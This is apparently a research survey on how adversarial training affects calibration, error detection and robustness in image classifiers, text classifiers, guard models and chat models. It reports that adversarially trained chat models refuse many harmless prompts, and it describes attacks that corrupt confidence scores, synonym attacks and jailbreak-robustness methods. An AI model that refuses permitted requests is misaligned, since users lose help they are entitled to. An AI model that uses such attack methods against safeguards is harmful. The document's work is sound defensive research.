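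Models with higher robust accuracy did not reliably rank their errors better. IKL-AT's accuracy on attacked images was 4.6 percentage points higher than the original method's, but it ranked its errors worse in all three settings. Averaged over four kinds of augmentation and over clean and attacked images, its accuracy was higher (69.9% against 68.1%) and its AUGRC was slightly worse (8.00 against 7.85).

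The original method and its AWP version also had better clean AUROC than the four methods related to TRADES, possibly because TRADES penalises instability in wrong answers too and so may preserve their high confidence. The original method raises the probability of the correct label on attacked images and does not penalise instability in wrong answers. Sournac and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

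With another augmentation method, AugMix, Sournac and colleagues measured the share of attacked images a network could answer with a 5% error rate on those it answered. The share was 26% for TRADES with AWP, 23% for IKL-AT and 18% for TRADES-EMFF. Each could have answered more than half if it had ranked all its correct answers above its wrong ones.

### Why error detection looks so good under AutoAttack

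Every method in the table has a higher AUROC under AutoAttack than on clean images, which is odd, since an attack should make errors harder to detect. AutoAttack's standard code may explain this. It changes an image only if it finds a perturbation that makes the network err, and otherwise returns the original. When evaluators use that code, the correct answers "under attack" are answers to clean images and keep their full confidence.

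PGD, as researchers usually run it, perturbs every image, including those whose predicted label it fails to change. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* also reports results for a 100-step PGD attack, and error detection looks much worse there. With Cutout augmentation, which hides random patches of the training images, IKL-AT's AUGRC was 12.1 under AutoAttack and 14.1 under PGD. It should have been lower under PGD, which is the weaker attack and left IKL-AT's accuracy about four points higher. If accuracy under PGD was about 60%, as the averages over all augmentations suggest, AUROC was only about 0.75, compared with 0.90 under AutoAttack.

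In Grabinski and colleagues' table, the robust networks' AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 under PGD may be high for a similar reason, if their right answers also came from clean images. Such figures still show that a confidence threshold can catch many successful attacks, but they are a poor guide to how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones when an attacker has altered every input.

### Evidential adversarial training

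The method that Sournac and colleagues propose, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), changes what the network outputs. For each class *c* it produces a non-negative amount of evidence *e*c, and adds 1 to get αc. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The network's prediction is the average of that distribution:

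$$\bar{\pi}_c=\frac{\alpha_c}{S}\qquad\text{where}\quad S=\sum_{c}\alpha_c$$

With ten classes and no evidence, every α is 1, their total *S* is 10 and each class has a probability of 0.1. With 90 units of evidence for "cat", its α is 91, *S* is 100 and the probability of "cat" is 0.91. With 45 units each for "cat" and "dog", both have a probability of 0.46, but *S* is still 100, so the distribution distinguishes conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence.

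The training loss has two parts. The first rewards evidence for the right class on clean images and penalises evidence for the others. The second penalises any difference between the logarithms of the α values on clean and attacked images, using a PGD attack to search for the perturbation that makes this difference largest. If no logarithm changes by more than ρ, each class probability changes by a factor of at most *e*^(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1, a probability of 0.50 stays between 0.41 and 0.61. Training encourages a small ρ but doesn't guarantee one on a new image.

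Averaged over augmentations and over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, EV-AT reached 71.8% accuracy and an AUGRC of 6.52. The best existing method, TRADES with AWP, reached 70.3% and 7.68. EV-AT's advantage over TRADES with AWP comes largely from better ranking. EV-AT ranks about as well as the original adversarial training, and its lower AUGRC in that comparison comes from higher accuracy.

Using AugMix, Sournac and colleagues removed or replaced parts of EV-AT to see which mattered. Replacing the evidential loss with ordinary log loss on clean images lowered AUROC from 0.84 to 0.80 on clean images and from 0.96 to 0.93 under AutoAttack. Removing AWP lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 56% to 50%. It also raised average AUGRC from 6.67 to 8.21, slightly worse than the 7.93 of the original adversarial training, so EV-AT needs AWP to beat the original method on these images.

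Another variant kept the evidential outputs but, like the original method, used PGD during training to raise log loss on the correct label. It ranked errors better than the full version, with an AUROC of 0.87 on clean images and 0.98 under AutoAttack, but was about one point less accurate under attack. This fits the idea that training with attacks on the correct label improves error ranking more than training with attacks that aim to change the output in general.

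The total evidence *S* affects rejection less than the design might suggest. Sournac and colleagues say they reject images whose predicted probabilities have high entropy, and those probabilities depend only on the ratios between the α values. Their main results for EV-AT differ slightly from those of a later test in which every method used entropy, so they may have used a different score for the main results. In the later test, EV-AT still had the lowest average AUGRC over clean and PGD-attacked images with Cutout, at 7.99 against 8.49 for TRADES with AWP.

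### Teaching a network to doubt attacked images

TRADES and EV-AT both try to keep a network's output the same under attack. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) instead trains the network to lose confidence as an image moves away from the original, so that attacked images fall below a confidence threshold and are rejected.

*Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) describes the training target as a mixture of the true label and equal probabilities for all classes. With *K* classes, it can be written as

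$$\tilde{y}=\lambda(\delta)\,y+\frac{1-\lambda(\delta)}{K}$$

Here *y* is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The weight λ is 1 for an unperturbed image and falls to 0 when the perturbation reaches the limit. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the target is 0.55 for the right class and 0.05 for each of the others. At the limit, every class has a target of 0.1.

Ordinary adversarial training pushes a network to be confident in the right answer anywhere within the perturbation limit. It doesn't cover larger perturbations or other kinds of attack, so the network may be confidently wrong on those. Confidence-calibrated training trains the network to become less confident as an input moves further in the direction of the attack. If the network continues that pattern beyond the limit, it will also have low confidence on attacks that weren't used in training, and those inputs will be rejected.

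Stutz and colleagues trained their model only on attacks that limit the change to each pixel. They report better robustness to larger perturbations, to attacks that limit the total size of the change or the number of altered pixels, and to corrupted images. Accuracy on clean images was also higher than with ordinary adversarial training. They tested the model with seven attacks, using up to 50 random restarts and 5,000 steps, and adapted the attacks to maximise confidence. This adaptation is essential because an attack that only changes the answer may leave the model's confidence below the threshold.

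In these results, a rejected attack counts as a success, which it does not in ordinary robust accuracy. This suits a system that can hand difficult cases to a person, but it works less well for a self-driving car that needs an answer immediately. An attacker may also still be able to disrupt the system by making it reject ordinary images.

The method is designed to make a network underconfident on attacked images so that a confidence threshold can separate them from clean ones. Despite the method's name, this isn't calibration in the usual sense. If a network still classifies 60% of attacked images correctly, calibrated confidence would average 60% across all attacked images, but the training target at the perturbation limit is 10% with ten classes.

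### Attacks on confidence alone

An attacker can also make a confidence threshold useless. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021), Galil and El-Yaniv describe an attack that lowers the confidence of right answers and raises the confidence of wrong ones, while limiting each perturbation so that the network's answer stays the same.

For example, suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 images, with confidence 0.95, and wrong on the other 10, with confidence 0.60. A threshold of 0.80 accepts all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The attacker then lowers confidence to 0.55 on the 90 images and raises it to 0.99 on the other 10. The same threshold now accepts only the wrong answers. Accuracy is still 90%, but AUROC has fallen from 1 to 0.

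Neither clean accuracy nor robust accuracy would reveal this weakness, because both depend only on the model's answers. Ledda and colleagues' uncertainty span, the range of entropy that an attacker can produce, comes closer to revealing it, but doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. The attacker in this example needs to know whether the answer is right, or at least guess well.

Adversarial training should offer some protection. Log loss rises when confidence in a right answer falls, or when confidence in a wrong answer rises at the expense of the right class. The attack therefore pushes the model in much the same direction as the attacks used in training, but stops before the answer changes. This may be why adversarial training partly limited the damage when *Calibration Attacks*, by Obadinma and colleagues, tested an attack of this kind.

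### Sets of answers with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers. The user chooses a target such as 90%, and the method guarantees that the set contains the right answer at least that often on average. In this field, "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the right answer, not the share of inputs that a model answers.

The most common version, split conformal prediction, uses labelled calibration images that the network did not train on. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, score each of the *n* calibration images as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the right class. For a target coverage of 1 − α, they set the cutoff *Q* at the (1 − α)(1 + 1/*n*) quantile of the scores. The prediction set for a new image contains every class whose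 probability is at least 1 − *Q*.

With 99 calibration images and a target of 90%, *Q* is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. If a network gives "cat" 0.60, "dog" 0.30 and "fox" 0.10, the set is {cat, dog}, and a larger set would mean the network is less certain.

The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but it requires the calibration and test images to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. An attack on only the test images breaks this condition. In the example, the network gives the right class a probability of at least 0.15 on about 90% of clean images. If an attack pushes that probability below 0.15 on half of the test images, half of the prediction sets will omit the right class.

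Qian and Xing propose attacking the calibration images as well. This lowers the probabilities of the correct classes during calibration, so the cutoff becomes more lenient and the prediction sets grow. If the calibration and test attacks are the same, the images are exchangeable again and the coverage guarantee holds. Coverage rises with the strength of the calibration attack and falls with the strength of the test attack.

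The defender usually doesn't know how strong the test attack will be, so Qian and Xing also ask how far it can vary while coverage stays within β of the target. For small attacks, they derive a range of width

$$\frac{\beta}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert\,g}$$

where ‖∇*f*‖ is how quickly the right class's probability changes with the input, and *g* is the density of those probabilities near the cutoff. A stronger calibration attack moves this range towards stronger test attacks but doesn't widen it. A network whose probabilities change less under perturbation should have a wider range, which is one reason to expect adversarial training to help.

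They tested the idea with vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 at several perturbation limits. The table gives results for a calibration attack of 8/255 and a target of 90%.

| Training limit | Coverage, test attack 2/255 | Coverage, test attack 8/255 | Coverage, test attack 14/255 | Average set size, test attack 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.97 |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.38 |
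| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.71 |
| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.11 |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.46 |

Calibrating on attacked images kept the standard network's coverage close to the target when the calibration and test attacks were equally strong, but the prediction sets contained almost eight of the ten classes and were nearly useless. Adversarial training at 4/255 cut the sets to 4.4 classes with similar coverage. It did little to make coverage less sensitive to attack strength. Coverage fell by 7.5 points between the weakest and strongest test attacks, compared with 7.8 for the standard network.

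The results for training limits of 12/255 and 16/255 look much less trustworthy. Coverage was around 70% under the weakest attack and rose as the attack became stronger, the reverse of what the theory predicts. The network trained at 12/255 also reached 90% coverage at 8/255 with only 1.11 classes per set. That probably requires higher accuracy under attack than the 75% that the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench achieves.

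A likely cause is that Qian and Xing used a single-step attack for training, calibration and testing. Networks trained this way can learn to recognise the pattern the attack adds to an image, and then do better on attacked images than on clean ones. A multi-step attack such as PGD usually exposes the problem. Under a stronger attack, the sets that were small at high training limits may therefore grow, and coverage may fall.

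Qian and Xing tested only attacked images, so their results don't show whether adversarial training enlarges prediction sets on clean ones. It probably does when it lowers accuracy enough. A standard CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy can reach 90% coverage without ever giving more than one class. To reach the same coverage, a robust network with 85% accuracy must give two or more classes for at least 5% of images.

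## Does adversarial fine-tuning calibrate text classifiers?

Adversarial fine-tuning has a small and inconsistent effect on the calibration of text classifiers. In the most detailed study of confidence and attacks, fine-tuning made a sentiment classifier slightly more overconfident, whereas robust image classifiers tend to become less confident. The study also found that extreme confidence can make a text classifier look about three times as robust as it is, so an apparent gain in robustness may only reflect a change in confidence.

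### How to perturb text

An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but can't do the same to a word, because words are discrete. Swapping "good" for "decent" may preserve the meaning of one sentence and change the meaning of another. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) argue in *FreeLB* that nobody can reliably build word swaps that keep the right label without human checks, because a word's meaning depends on its context.

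Their method instead perturbs word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. These numbers are continuous, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a labelled task, then approximately minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here *X* is the sequence of embeddings, δₜ is the perturbation after *t* steps of PGD and *K* is the number of steps. PGD-based adversarial training normally updates the weights using only the final perturbation. FreeLB averages over the perturbations from all the steps, which adds almost no computation because each step already does most of what is needed.

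Accuracy on unperturbed inputs rose, unlike in most image experiments. The average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, went from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large.

A perturbed embedding usually matches no real word, so a model that resists such perturbations may still fail when an attacker edits the text. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) found in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that perturbing the input text gave better robustness, while perturbing embeddings gave better generalisation. The ASCC method tries to make embedding perturbations more realistic by limiting them to mixtures of a word's synonyms. The simplest approach is to attack a trained model and add the altered sentences to the training data.

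FreeLB is still in use, but it is slow. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), it scored the same as a penalty for inconsistent outputs, which takes less compute. The team dropped FreeLB when they moved to a larger model.

### Confidence after adversarial fine-tuning

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative.

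| Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.96% | 97.08% | 8.1 points |
| PGD on embeddings | 88.24% | 97.56% | 9.3 points |
| ASCC | 87.77% | 97.50% | 9.7 points |

Adversarial training widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points. This is weak evidence of harm, because the change is small and was measured with one model on one dataset, but there is no sign of the lower confidence seen in image classifiers. The theory that predicts lower confidence assumes unlimited data, whereas this model was trained on only about 8,500 reviews.

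These gaps are more reliable than the paper's ECE figures. The paper reports an ECE of 48.8% for the standard model, but a model with 88.96% accuracy and 97.08% mean confidence must have an ordinary ECE between 8.1% and 14.0%.

Adversarial training also did little for robustness. TextFooler, a common attack, replaces the words that it estimates contribute most to the model's answer with synonyms. Accuracy under TextFooler was 17.8% with standard training, 19.9% with PGD on embeddings, 19.5% with FreeLB and 15.1% with ASCC. Training on added sentences altered by DeepWordBug, which edits characters, raised accuracy under that attack from 20.1% to 37.4%, but accuracy under TextFooler only reached 22.4%.

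### How extreme confidence hides errors from an attack

Raina and colleagues then changed only the standard model's temperature, raising its mean confidence to 99.98%. Every answer on clean text stayed the same, but accuracy rose from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler and from 20.1% to 65.6% under DeepWordBug.

Temperature scaling never changes a model's answers, so the rescaled model misclassifies every altered review that the original does. It only seems more robust because TextFooler is worse at finding those reviews.

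Suppose the score for "positive" exceeds the score for "negative" by 4, which gives a confidence of 0.982. Deleting one word lowers the difference to 2 and the confidence to 0.881. Deleting a different word instead lowers them only to 3.5 and 0.971, so the attack should start with the first of these words. At a temperature of 0.1, the three differences become 40, 20 and 35, and 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds all three confidences to exactly 1. The attack then has no basis for choosing between the words.

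Raina and colleagues compared TextFooler's word rankings for the original and overconfident models. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With two classes, rescaling would preserve the ranking in exact arithmetic, so rounding is probably a large part of the problem.

Extreme underconfidence had a similar but weaker effect. With mean confidence lowered to almost exactly 50%, accuracy was 21.0% under TextFooler and 32.2% under DeepWordBug. The effect was much larger on AGNews, a set of news articles in four categories. There, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.6% to 59.2% for the underconfident model and to 84.8% for the overconfident one.

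### Restoring a normal temperature

An evaluator with access to the logits can undo the disruption. Raina and colleagues fitted a temperature on labelled validation data, ran each attack on the rescaled model, and then tested the altered reviews on the original model. For the overconfident model, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 54.4% to 17.8%, erasing the entire gain. Under DeepWordBug, it fell from 65.6% to 21.6%, erasing 97% of the gain.

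Fitting a temperature did not work for the underconfident model, whose confidence stayed at about 50%. Raina and colleagues suggest that the fitting failed because the right temperature lies in the narrow range between 0 and 1. They instead searched for the temperature that made DeepWordBug most successful on validation data. Using that temperature brought accuracy under TextFooler back to 17.8%, but the search is slower than fitting because each candidate temperature requires a new round of attacks.

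Testing a model on reviews altered to fool another model is not an adequate substitute for attacking it directly. One overconfident model had 52.5% accuracy on reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the standard model, but 18.4% when the attack used its own rescaled outputs.

### How gradient normalisation creates false robustness

That overconfident model came from a training method, not a deliberate change of temperature. Raina and colleagues had adapted Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi-AT), a form of adversarial training from computer vision, and noticed that the model's mean confidence on clean reviews was 99.97%. They traced this to gradient normalisation, which rescales every update's gradient to the same length. Mean confidence was 96.98% without normalisation and 97.16% with gradient clipping, which shortens only unusually long gradients.

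A likely explanation is that reviews the model already classifies confidently produce very small gradients. Normalisation enlarges these gradients, so the model keeps making its logits more extreme even when there is almost nothing left to correct.

The same thing happened when they added normalisation to other training methods. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler before and after the evaluator fits a temperature.

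| Fine-tuning | Mean confidence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.08% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Standard, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD on embeddings | 97.56% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| PGD on embeddings, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| DDi-AT | 99.97% | 56.5% | 18.4% |

Without normalisation, the modest gain from PGD remained after the temperature check. When normalisation was used, adversarial training did not improve robustness to this attack, but a developer could have reported that it had tripled robustness.

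### Training at a high temperature

Training at a high temperature produced a smaller but real improvement. Raina and colleagues divided the logits by 200 during training, so the model had to space them much further apart to reach the same loss. They then fitted a temperature before each attack so that extreme confidence could not inflate the results. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug. Clean accuracy fell by one point, to 87.6%.

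They suggest that the larger logit differences make the answer harder to change. But scale alone can't explain the gain, so the high temperature must also have changed what the model learned. They leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

Combining the high temperature with adversarial training gave little further benefit against TextFooler, with accuracies of 24.6% to 27.4%. On tweets labelled by emotion, the high temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 5.8% to 6.4%.

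With this method, the classifier must also be calibrated afterwards, because logits that give moderate confidence at a temperature of 200 give near certainty at a temperature of 1.

### Other measurements of calibration

Few other studies have measured calibration after adversarial fine-tuning. Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023) provide the broadest comparison in *ROAST*, where they fine-tuned models for sentiment classification and entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Their ECE figures are averages over ordinary test sets, test sets from other sources and adversarial test sets. The table gives results for RoBERTa-large.

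| Fine-tuning | ECE, sentiment | ECE, entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.1% | 12.6% |
| One-step embedding perturbation | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| FreeLB | 6.5% | 12.3% |
| SMART (embedding perturbation with limits on each update) | 6.3% | 11.4% |
| No attack, weights kept close to the pretrained ones | 5.0% | 10.8% |

The adversarial methods in the table helped a little, but keeping the weights close to their pretrained values helped more on both tasks. Fine-tuning may damage calibration the pretrained model already had, and preventing that damage doesn't require adversarial methods.

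Across six language models and both tasks, fine-tuning with one-step embedding perturbation lowered ECE in eight cases and raised it in four, though many of the changes were within the variation between runs. Average ECE fell from 11.1% to 10.0%. The two largest improvements came with accuracy gains of 4 and 9 points on the adversarial test sets, so part of the benefit probably comes from more correct answers, as with adversarially trained image classifiers on corrupted images.

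Other methods penalise sharp changes in a model's internal representations without searching for adversarial inputs. In *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jukić and Šnajder (2024) found that their version, JacHess, improved LLaMA-2-7b's average Brier score from 0.167 to 0.089 on six two-class tasks. An earlier smoothness penalty slightly worsened the score of another model, OPT-1.3b. The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, and JacHess also improved accuracy, so these figures don't show how much calibration improved.

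*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) argues that smoothness improves calibration because confidence then changes gradually as the input changes. But confidence that changes gradually can still be too high everywhere. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, combined a smoothness penalty with training to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. They report lower ECE and better error detection than existing calibration methods, but these gains can't be attributed to the smoothness penalty alone.

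In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used ordinary paraphrases to train guard models, which judge whether a chatbot's response is safe. They trained each guard to give all paraphrases of a response a similar safety score, without correct labels. The table gives ECE for the larger model in each of three families.

| Guard model | Original | Temperature scaling only | Paraphrase training only | Both |
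|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 0.256 | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.118 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.484 | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.237 |

Paraphrase training improved calibration for LLaMA Guard and ShieldGemma, which were badly overconfident, but worsened it for Granite Guardian, which was already well calibrated. Granite Guardian's fitted temperature fell from 0.96 to 0.57, which indicates that training made it underconfident. Lowering confidence likewise helps image classifiers only when they start out overconfident. Temperature scaling alone did slightly better than paraphrase training for LLaMA Guard and clearly better for ShieldGemma, but combining the two methods worked best for all three models.

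### Why robustness and calibration need joint measurement

Temperature can distort measures of consistency as well as measures of accuracy under attack. Pinneri and Louizos counted how often at least one paraphrase changed a guard model's verdict, grouping responses by whether their original safety score was low, middling or high. Temperature scaling lowered ShieldGemma 9B's average rate across the groups from 29.8% to 1.1%, but only because it moved responses between groups. As they acknowledge, it changed no verdicts. When they grouped responses by verdict instead, the rates were identical before and after scaling.

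False robustness can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Raina and colleagues trained DDi-AT with three or seven PGD steps per example and tested both models under PWWS, another synonym attack. The three-step model looked much more robust, at 61% accuracy compared with 40% for the seven-step model. After temperature fitting, the three-step model's accuracy was 23%, below the seven-step model's 31%.

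Raina and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the temperature in every robustness evaluation. Reporting ECE alongside robustness is also useful, especially for defences that alter a model's scores. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) notes that a model that returned the same score for every input would defeat any attack that relies on scores. The paper's defence adds randomness inside the model. It changed the model's ECE from 3.9% to 2.3% on AGNews and from 6.3% to 6.9% on IMDB film reviews, so its apparent robustness did not come from making the scores meaningless.

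Even with a sensible temperature, an attack can still be too weak to expose a model's vulnerabilities. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked models that rank search results or grade chatbot responses, testing up to 256 candidate edits at each of up to 512 steps. They found that smaller search budgets could make the models look misleadingly robust.

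## Does adversarial fine-tuning make generative models more factual?

In the main published comparisons, adversarial fine-tuning makes chat models harder to misuse but not more factual. Accuracy on knowledge tests usually stays about the same or falls by a few percentage points, and the models refuse more harmless requests. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, allow a more direct test because their false answers are easy to count. A robust image encoder makes these models far more accurate on attacked images but usually less accurate on ordinary ones.

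Developers of chat models use adversarial training to prevent harmful output however a request is worded, as Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. This differs from adversarial training for image classifiers, which aims to keep their answers correct under attack. The right reply to a harmful request is a refusal, regardless of the facts.

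### What chat models learn from adversarial training

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturbs the embeddings of a harmful request, much as FreeLB does for text classifiers. Each harmful request *x* comes with a harmful reply *h* and a refusal *r*. An attack looks for the perturbation δ, within a set limit, that makes the harmful reply most probable. Leaving out weights and cutoffs, training then minimises

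$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r)}\big[\log p_\theta(h\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)}\big[\log p_\theta(v\mid u)\big]$$

The first term makes the harmful reply less likely, and the second makes the fixed refusal "Sorry, I can't do that." more likely. The last term uses ordinary conversations, with prompt *u* and reply *v*, to stop the model from refusing everything. A variant called CAPO doesn't need them, because its loss limits how far the model's probabilities move from their original values.

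Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a model's activations, the numbers it computes between its layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat the model as two functions. The first, *f*, turns the request into activations, and the second, *g*, turns the activations into a reply:

$$\min_\theta L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,r\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \delta=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,h\big)$$

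The attacker pushes the model's activations towards the harmful reply, and the model learns to refuse anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues expected perturbing activations to work better than perturbing the input because activations represent more abstract features. They also use the method to remove models' knowledge of chosen subjects.

Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) addresses a different weakness. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods train on too narrow a range of harmful requests. DAT uses a second language model to generate varied requests that could lead to a given harmful reply, and then applies CAT to them. It also replaces the ordinary-conversation term with

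$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid u)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid u)\big)\Big]$$

This term is zero when the model gives the same probabilities as it did before training. It therefore helps preserve what the model knows, but also its mistakes and any miscalibration.

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, drop the fixed refusal. Their method (ASD) uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the student, receives the altered request and writes a reply. The other, the teacher, has frozen weights and receives the original request, sometimes with an instruction to refuse. At each position in a harmful reply, training moves the student's next-token probabilities *p* towards the teacher's probabilities *q* by minimising

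$$\sum_{v}p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Suppose the student has begun to comply. It gives a probability of 0.9 to a token that continues complying and 0.1 to one that starts a refusal, while the teacher gives 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is 1.76, and it falls to zero if the student matches the teacher. Because the student trains on its own replies, it can learn to refuse even after it has begun to comply. Training on a fixed refusal mainly affects how a reply begins.

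Refusals vary far more under ASD than under DAT. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 replies to unaltered harmful requests from each version of Qwen2.5-14B. The DAT version gave the same reply 99.7% of the time, while the ASD version gave 99,981 different replies.

None of the four objectives rewards a model for correcting a factual error. The refusal terms apply only to harmful requests, and the other terms train the model to reproduce existing replies or its own earlier probabilities, so any gain in factual accuracy would be a side effect.

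### Scores before and after training

Most of these papers test knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Xhonneux and colleagues also report scores on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades open-ended replies. They also report the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model | Training | MMLU | MT-Bench, out of 10 | Harmless requests answered |
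|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 69.4% → 67.3% | 8.14 → 7.39 | 97.5% → 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 69.4% → 67.2% | 8.14 → 7.53 | 97.5% → 90% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 38.9% → 38.3% | 5.76 → 4.64 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 38.9% → 37.5% | 5.76 → 4.58 | 100% → 100% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 54.3% → 50.7% | 6.74 → 5.81 | 100% → 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | Probably CAT | 60.3% → 56.7% | 7.28 → 5.51 | 100% → 99% |
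| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 43.2% → 43.0% | 6.27 → 6.04 | 97.5% → 95% |

The paper's table labels the Zephyr model CAPO, but its text describes CAPO training only for Phi-3-Mini and Gemma.

MMLU accuracy fell in all seven comparisons. Each score comes from 5,700 questions and has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the losses of 3.6 points for Mistral and Zephyr are probably real, while the smallest losses could be due to chance. MT-Bench scores also fell in every comparison, by as much as 1.8 points for Zephyr. MT-Bench measures overall quality, so these drops don't show whether the replies contained more false statements.

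Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with a combination of embedding and activation perturbations. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3% and its MT-Bench score fell from 8.4 to 8.3. It still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but the researchers counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases, which can miss less direct refusals.

The same kind of training looks much more costly on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Hu and colleagues report these results:

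| Training | Llama-3-8B: MMLU | Llama-3-8B: XSTest answered | Qwen2.5-14B: MMLU | Qwen2.5-14B: XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.8% | 66.0% | 78.9% | 74.8% |
| CAT | 63.7% | 46.4% | 78.7% | 54.4% |
| LAT | 61.9% | 44.4% | – | – |
| DAT | 63.9% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 46.4% |

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested some of the same models alongside their own. Their XSTest figures aren't comparable with the ones above, because the original Llama answered 80% of the prompts in their tests and 66% in the earlier ones.

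| Training | Llama-3-8B: MMLU | Llama-3-8B: XSTest answered | Qwen2.5-14B: MMLU | Qwen2.5-14B: XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.8% | 80.0% | 78.9% | 84.0% |
| LAT | 61.9% | 52.8% | – | – |
| DAT | 63.1% | 42.4% | 77.3% | 50.0% |
| ASD | 63.3% | 44.0% | 78.2% | 31.2% |

ASD greatly improved robustness. Before it, at least one attack could elicit each of 100 harmful behaviours from both Qwen and Llama. Afterwards, this was true of only 14 behaviours for Qwen and 8 for Llama. MMLU accuracy fell by less than a point, but the share of XSTest prompts that Qwen answered fell from 84% to 31%.

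Standard MMLU scoring can miss this kind of damage because it doesn't put the model in chat mode, where it would be likely to refuse. Xhonneux and colleagues asked the 5,700 questions in chat format. The original models they tested this way refused none, while the adversarially trained Zephyr refused 217, or 3.8%. Another Zephyr model, trained with an older method called R2D2, refused 308, although it scored 61.7% on MMLU in the standard format.

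The R2D2 model also refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Many harmful requests in its training data were blunt commands, and it had apparently learned to associate commands with harm. Training the model against one kind of prompt alteration had made it oversensitive to changes in phrasing.

The main comparisons in these four papers include no measure of calibration and don't use TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Evaluators who already score MMLU from the probability of each option could compute expected calibration error (ECE) with little extra work. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) also evaluates models on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. The "calibration" in its title seems to concern wrongly refused requests, not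 confidence.

### Do the attacks cause the change, or the fine-tuning?

Any fine-tuning can change what a model gets right, so a before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues also ran CAPO without attacks, which gives a closer comparison. ARC-Challenge is a multiple-choice science test.

| Model and test | Original | CAPO without attacks | CAPO with attacks |
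|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, MMLU | 38.9% | 38.8% | 37.5% |
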